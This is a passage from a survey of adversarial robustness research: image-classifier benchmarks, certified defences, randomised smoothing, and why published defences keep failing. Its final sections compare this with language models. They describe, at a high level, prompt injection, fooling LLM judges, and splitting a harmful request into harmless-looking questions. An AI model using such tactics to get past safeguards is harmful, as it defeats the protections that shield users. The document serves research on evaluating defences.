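Robust models also lose less accuracy on unmodified images than they used to. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 model classifies 87.14% of these images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the current leader and 94.78% for the undefended network in the ranking.

More training data explains much of the rise from 44% to 74%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and developers now add millions of artificial ones from image generators. The ranking includes two networks of the same design that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020. The one trained without additional images has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with them has 65.87%.

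Larger networks also help. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with the same 100 million generated images, and robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for the smallest to 63.38% for the next and 66.10% for the largest. The current leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a very large network trained with 300 million generated images. Its training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

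Larger models and datasets have also raised the reported results on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on about a billion images. The model is not in the RobustBench table, so the benchmark's maintainers have not checked the figure.

Adding something new to an adversarially trained network makes an adaptive attack necessary again. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, inserts an extra operation into a finished network. It seemed to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but Auto-PGD combined with BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%. On another network, the same attack turned an apparent rise from 71.07% to 72.08% into a fall to 68.94%. Under the strongest known attack on each version, both networks are slightly less accurate with MeanSparse than without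 it.

Adversarial training remains the usual starting point for new work. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) call it one of the most effective defences in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, and use AutoAttack as the standard test. They trained each version of their networks once because training takes so much computation, and warn that their results may vary between runs.

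### How far scale can go

To predict the effect of further scaling, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven levels of image quality. They fitted the results to a formula that, for perfect images, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of images, and $L$ a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the constant $E$ remains. Poorer images change both $B$ and $E$, so a developer can't fully make up for low quality by generating more images.

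The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the current leading defence, so the prediction extends far beyond what the researchers could measure. It also assumes today's training methods and network designs, and a better method could change how accuracy grows with computation.

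Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. They had trouble reproducing some of the best results exactly and suggested that small changes in the training setup can matter. This is another reason to test the developers' own weights instead of a retrained network.

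Human performance may stop near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original label. People no longer saw a horse in one image labelled "horse", for instance. This is stronger evidence for Fort's objection than his two images, though the study was small. If the estimate is right, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to disagree with people on about a tenth of the images. The usual bound would then be slightly too large for its purpose, and part of the gap between 74% and 100% would be due to the test.

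### Proving robustness

Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that none exists within the bound. The simplest method calculates the range of values each part of the network can take. For the small linear classifier used earlier, the margin is $2a - b - 0.4$ and the input is (0.5, 0.4). At a bound of 0.05, $a$ is at least 0.45 and $b$ is at most 0.45, so the margin is at least 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05. Because the margin stays positive, no allowed change can cause an error.

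For a neural network, the verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer, but the ranges become wider than they should. If the network subtracts a value between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself, the result is always 0, but a method that doesn't track that the two values are the same gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the ranges can be so wide that the proof fails even for an image with no adversarial example. Developers therefore train networks specifically to keep the ranges narrow, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

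Another approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores never change by more than the image does, measured in l-2 distance. If the top class leads the runner-up by $m$, no change to the image with l-2 size smaller than $m/\sqrt{2}$ can alter the predicted class. A lead of 0.2 thus guarantees that the prediction stays the same for changes up to about 0.14.

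*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that one group reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 by adding a million generated images to the training data. This doesn't beat the 73.71% in the ranking, because researchers usually certify such networks for l-2 changes of only 36/255, or about 0.14. In the paper's own experiments with 1-Lipschitz networks, each doubling of the data helped less than the previous one, and adding data without enlarging the network eventually stopped helping.

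### Randomised smoothing

Both methods depend on the structure of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a guarantee that works for any classifier $f$. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

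The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$. Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat", where $p$ is more than half. If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$ too. The old and new distributions overlap, so a small shift can't change $p$ much, and the proof bounds this change.

1. Consider every possible classifier that labels a share $p$ of the original cloud "cat". The worst one for the defender loses the most "cat" votes when the cloud moves.
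2. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It says "cat" on the side that the attacker is moving away from.
3. Only the noise along the direction of $\delta$ now matters, and it follows an ordinary bell curve. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$, the boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image.
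4. After the move, the image is closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the share of "cat" votes is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The formula is exact for the linear classifier. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the classifier labels 81.4% of noisy copies of (0.5, 0.4) correctly. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.814)$ is about 0.894, the radius $R$ is 0.089, the same as the distance to the nearest l-2 adversarial example calculated earlier. For a more complicated boundary, the true distance can be larger than $R$.

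Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a real network, so the defender estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The table shows the result for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Labelled "cat" | Lower limit for $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |

If the defender knew that $p$ was exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64. Using a hundred times as many copies recovers most of the difference, but the defender has to run the network on every copy.

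These l-2 radii are too small to cover the usual l-infinity bound of 8/255, which allows l-2 changes of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies doesn't certify a radius of 1.74. With this amount of noise, the defender would need more than 27,000 copies, all labelled "cat".

### The gap between the two bounds

A certificate gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. One network in the RobustBench ranking, published in 2020, has both bounds at a perturbation size of 8/255.

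| Network | Clean accuracy | Proven | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified network from 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.68% | No proof | 73.71% |

The proof covers 3,224 of the 10,000 test images for the certified network. The network misclassifies another 6,736, either unmodified or under attack, which leaves 40 undecided. A better attack might break some of those 40, or a better proof might cover them. The size of such a gap is not enough to tell whether the attack is weak or the proof is loose.

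For the best adversarially trained network, all 7,371 images that survived the attack are undecided. It could be less robust than the certified network only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on more than 4,100 of them, which is very hard to believe because better attacks have changed the results for similar networks so little. A user who needs a guarantee has to accept the certified network's lower accuracy, but anyone else would do better with the adversarially trained one. Certified training has had several years to improve since 2020, so the table doesn't show its current best results.

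### What a certificate leaves to check

The proof behind a certified defence applies to a mathematical description of the classifier, which the code may not match. An evaluator can test this by attacking certified images within their certified radius. Any adversarial example found there means that the code, the proof or the attack has an error. The evaluator should also check that the deployed system is the certified one. With randomised smoothing, this means the same noise and voting rule, because the underlying network has no guarantee when used alone.

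Sampling adds a small risk of error. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. The defender also has to choose the leading class with one set of noisy copies and estimate $p$ with another, because using the same copies for both would bias the estimate upwards.

The guarantee assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies, but a system in use votes with a limited number. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct class may have only slightly more than half the votes, and a sample of 100 copies could easily favour another class. A system can reduce this risk by returning no answer when the vote is close, but an attacker can then cause it to return no answer.

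Computers also round their calculations, while most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Rounding hardly matters if a verifier finds that the margin stays above 0.05, but with a margin of 0.000000001, single-precision arithmetic could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. To prevent this, a verifier can round every range outwards or require a safety margin.

Finally, a proof covers only the changes in its threat model. A certificate for an l-2 distance of 0.5 provides no guarantee for a rotated image, or for a sticker that covers part of a road sign. If a change within the bound turns the picture into something else, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will keep giving its original answer, which is now wrong.

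### Wording a positive result

No attack can show that a defence is robust. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, an accurate statement would be: "Under AutoAttack, with l-infinity changes of at most 8/255, the network classifies 73.71% of the test images correctly, so its robust accuracy at this bound is at most 73.71%. RobustBench listed no stronger attack on 2 April 2026."

This is enough for an adversarially trained network, because many people have attacked others like it. A new kind of defence has no such history, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it needs a high degree of evidence to convince other researchers. They say that evaluators should apply the known techniques rigorously until the defence breaks or they have run out of things to try. A reader can judge whether that happened only if the evaluator reports the effort in detail:

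- the exact code and weights, the number of test images, and the full threat model, including any limit on queries or computing
- each attack with its loss, steps, restarts and random draws, and how much the result changed when the evaluator increased them
- the adaptive attacks, the weakness each one targeted, and the ideas that failed
- the results of checks on the attack itself, such as its success with no bound or on planted adversarial examples
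- who did the work, how long it took, and whether they had helped develop the defence

With invented numbers, the result might read: "Two researchers who had not worked on the defence spent three weeks attacking it. Their best attack left 58% of 1,000 images correctly classified at 8/255. Doubling the steps and restarts lowered this by 0.2 percentage points, and the attack found 98% of planted adversarial examples. We know of no stronger attack." The last sentence covers only what the researchers know, and somebody else might still find a stronger attack.

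A certified result is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, whereas an attack result is an upper bound. For the 2020 network, a certified result would be that at least 32.24% of the test images stay correctly classified under every l-infinity change of up to 8/255, provided that the verifier's code is correct and allows for rounding. With randomised smoothing, the evaluator would also report the confidence level, the amount of noise and the number of noisy copies.

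## Why such checks are expected for image models

Anyone who claims to have broken an image defence can share the altered images, and anyone with the model can test them. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) remarks that security researchers who think a defence doesn't work can break it, while researchers in most fields who think a result is wrong can only complain and hope that somebody listens.

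### What makes the check possible

Attacks on image classifiers have an exact definition of success. Test images come with correct labels, so an attack succeeds if the classifier outputs a different label, and nobody has to judge how bad the output is. A single number, such as 8/255, limits how much the attack may change an image. Two people scoring the same set of images will therefore get the same result.

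The search for adversarial examples is also easy to automate. An attack can treat pixel values as continuous, so it can follow the gradient in small steps. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, which compares image classifiers with language models, that automated attacks on classifiers were better than people at finding the worst case. They write that the evaluator only has to ensure that the gradient is smooth and leads to adversarial examples. The history of gradient masking shows that evaluations have often failed to meet even this condition.

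Finally, developers can share the whole defence. Carlini and colleagues regard the source code as its definitive description, because a conference paper of about eight pages often can't include every detail. Their 2019 guide asks developers to publish the trained weights and a one-line script that runs the complete defence on an image. Checks take much longer without code. For the study of ICLR 2018 defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking the rebuilt versions.

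By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they studied, either from public releases or by asking the developers. But published code can stop working over time, as Carlini and colleagues found when they collected defences for their 2025 benchmark.

### How adaptive testing became the norm

These conditions made checks possible, but most developers at first tested their defences only against existing attacks. After defences were repeatedly broken, other researchers changed what evidence they would accept. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be less robust than reported. By 2024, Carlini said he had broken more than 30 published defences.

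In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues draw on this experience to advise developers to try as hard as they can to show that a finished defence doesn't work. They consider an evaluation without such an attempt fundamentally flawed, and say that testing only with non-adaptive attacks is of very limited use. Their checklist divides common mistakes into three groups.

| Group | Examples of what to check |
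|---|---|
| Severe flaws, which can invalidate the whole claim | The paper states a precise threat model, attacks the complete defence adaptively, reports clean accuracy, and comes with code and weights |
| Common pitfalls, which apply to many defences | Doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack more successful, and the paper doesn't compare the defence with one that is already broken |
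| Special cases | A new attack also works on defences that are known to be weak, and the developers have tested each part of a combined defence separately |

Every item is on the list because it would have exposed the flaw in several real evaluations. Even so, the first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly. Adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy every item.

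Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures come from small groups of papers that researchers had chosen in different ways, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the exact shares. Carlini wrote that three of the thirteen papers behind the 2020 figure had no serious adaptive attack, which makes the share 77% rather than nearly all. The guide can't explain the whole rise, since the share had already reached a third before it appeared.

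The thirteen defences failed anyway. Carlini was most troubled that their developers knew about gradient masking and argued at length that it did not explain their results.

### Too few expert reviewers

In the same 2020 blog post, Carlini gives three reasons why leading conferences keep accepting broken defences. One is that proper evaluation is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security.

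Another reason is a shortage of reviewers who can recognise a bad evaluation. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, had each recently received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defences. If each paper has a 95% chance of getting at least one capable reviewer, the chance that all of 50 papers do is only 8%, so a few weak papers will get through review by luck at almost every conference.

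Third, developers gain nothing by breaking their own defences. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then finds a successful attack has a negative result, which is hard to publish. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of planning a bad evaluation, but strong attacks take time to develop, and developers have little reason to spend that time if nobody requires it.

He also blames reviewers for rejecting modest claims. A defence that works only against a limited attacker could be useful, but he has seen reviewers reject good papers on such defences for not covering every threat model. This encourages developers to make the broadest claims, which are the least likely to be true.

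The shortage of reviewers has probably become worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, a proposal for reforming machine-learning conferences, that submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to more than 27,000 in 2025. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, but finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a defence with impossible claims in 2023 and another, Sabre, in 2024. The 2023 paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at an l-infinity bound of 2.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a bound of 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other. The paper also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the pixels in a picture of a digit would still fail, although that area usually contains nearly the whole digit.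 A reviewer could have spotted both errors without running any code.

Carlini acknowledges that reviewers are volunteers and often overworked. He finds it harder to understand why so few people try to break these defences after publication, when hundreds or thousands now have the skills. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next defence from a leading security conference before he does.

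### How a 2026 paper tests its own defence

New papers often run many of the recommended tests, but the results don't always change the headline claim. The randomised classifier of Habibi and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10, is a good example. Its internal units behave like coupled oscillators that pull their neighbours into step, and they start from a random state. The paper reports these results under l-infinity changes of up to 8/255:

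| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, version for randomised models | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Adversarial examples made on another network | 70.59% |

Square Attack did worse than the attacks that use gradients, as expected. But in the last row, an attacker who never used the defended network did six points better than the white-box attack, which is one of the standard warning signs. Taking the worst result for each image would give a robust accuracy of at most about 71%, yet the abstract reports 76.63%.

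PGD had not quite converged either, since accuracy still fell slightly, from 76.51% to 76.10%, between 50 and 100 steps.

Habibi and colleagues publish the transfer result and say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy further. They call their AutoAttack test adaptive because it averages over the random starting states. By the 2019 guide's definition, an adaptive attack would also be designed around the oscillators, and none of the tests they list is. Some other recent papers, such as the one on ATAC, do include attacks designed around their own defences.

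Outdated tests are also a problem in research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that few papers used recent attacks. The newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021.

### What happens to a paper after a break

Often, nothing happens to a paper after someone finds a flaw in it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no standard way to attach a correction. The conferences also can't make authors withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them.

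Critiques published elsewhere also reach fewer readers. One response to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, in the online journal Distill, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their case rests partly on anecdotes, because there is little systematic evidence about what happens after a critique.

The dispute over Sabre shows that a conference may be able to do little. While waiting for the third version of the code, Carlini wrote to the developers six times in six weeks. He then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but they could not get the information either. He published a blog post only after both attempts failed.

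Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for refutations and critiques. Experts would review each submission, and the criticised paper's authors could take part. The track would give researchers a reason to check other people's work and make the results easier to find. NeurIPS published the proposal among its position papers in 2025, and its *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* panel discussed it along with two others.

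Image defences need such a track less than many other subjects do, because readers can confirm a break without trusting the person who reports it. The main conferences have also published large studies of broken defences, including the 2018 study at ICML. But an attack on a single defence can easily end up as a preprint or a blog post that later readers of the original paper never see.

### Why language models are harder to check

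Adaptive testing has spread to defences for language models, as in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that language models lack nearly everything that makes the check straightforward for image classifiers.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | A wrong label | Often an answer that someone judges harmful |
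| Limit on the attacker | A number, such as 8/255 | Usually none |
| Search | Gradient steps on pixel values | Changes to text, often written by people |
| Cost of the defence | Lower clean accuracy | Less useful answers across many different tasks |
| Repeating the test | Fixed weights that others can download | Often a closed system that changes without notice |

Evaluators often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if the answer is useless, and an attacker may be able to fool it. If a defence contains a filter that resembles the judge, the defence will score almost perfectly, because the filter blocks exactly the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful. Harmful answers that both miss will still get through.

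Limiting how much an attacker can change an image makes sense because a large change could also change the correct label. Attacks on language models have no equivalent original to stay close to, because instructions for building a bomb are unwanted whatever the user typed. Some limit is still necessary, since asking a model to repeat a harmful text reveals no new weakness, but researchers have not agreed on which prompts should count as attacks.

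Searching for attacks is harder with text than with images because text consists of separate symbols, and a small step along a gradient doesn't lead to another valid sentence. Attackers also have to choose a substitute goal, such as making the answer begin with an agreement to help. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people found better attacks than automated methods did. That evidence may be going out of date, given the automated attacks in the 2026 Claudini study.

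The contrast is weaker for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. If the attacker wants the system to send an email, for example, a program can check whether it did. But the attacker can still write almost anything, so the problem of setting a limit remains.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views:

- Researchers may have made the problem harder by choosing a more realistic one. They could have studied language models under artificial limits, such as a prefix of fixed length, but mostly decided not to.
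- Preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying images. A classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
- Several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They agree that such systems protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems prevent rigorous testing.
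- Newer models seem harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

They recommend that researchers seeking to advance scientific understanding work on narrow, well-defined problems where they can measure progress. Image classification supports this advice only in part. Researchers have used clear rules to expose dozens of false claims, but after more than a decade of work, the best network in the CIFAR-10 ranking still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

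### Whether small changes matter

The limit on how much an attacker may change an image makes defences easy to test, but it is also the most disputed part of the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice. They found no convincing example, although more than fifty papers had required roughly this of attackers.

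Attackers usually have easier options than adversarial examples. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to avoid automatic detection, because viewers will put up with obvious changes. For getting past a face-recognition checkpoint that also has a guard, a good mask is better than patterned glasses that fool only the computer.

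Small-norm limits don't describe invisible changes well. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to notice, but it changes many pixel values by a large amount and exceeds most l-infinity bounds.

There is also little evidence that real attackers use gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people from industry, could not identify any who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding for attacks on systems that detect network intrusions. Attackers rarely have access to the weights of such systems and can't alter network traffic as freely as pixels, so this finding is weaker evidence about attacks on images. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack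 Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real attacks on a wider range of systems and finds that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent.

Carlini and colleagues accept that small-norm limits don't match real threats well. Their reply is that a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones too. Write $S(x)$ for the images within the small bound and $R(x)$ for all the images a real attacker could use. Then

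$$S(x) \subseteq R(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust accuracy over } R \,\le\, \text{robust accuracy over } S$$

If a classifier has a robust accuracy of 44% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, its accuracy can't exceed 44% against an attacker who may also crop or rotate the picture. This limit applies only to attackers who can make all the same small changes. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't set every pixel that a camera records, so a failure at 8/255 doesn't prove that stickers would fool the classifier.

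Passing the test proves much less than failing it because, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes, robustness gained through adversarial training doesn't carry over to other threat models.

Robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues think this loss isn't worth accepting for a stop-sign classifier that may never face such an attack. In the CIFAR-10 ranking, the leading defended network is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the undefended one. If all errors are equally bad, the defended network makes fewer errors only when attackers have altered more than roughly 1.5% of the images.

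The two sides partly agree, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Gilmer and colleagues object to defences that claim to improve security, but accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. Carlini and colleagues give two that don't require a real attacker: measuring how a system behaves in the worst case, and comparing it with human vision. In their 2019 checklist, they ask papers that claim to improve security for a threat model that describes a realistic attacker. They also recommend testing defences meant to work generally on rotated, shifted and noisy images.
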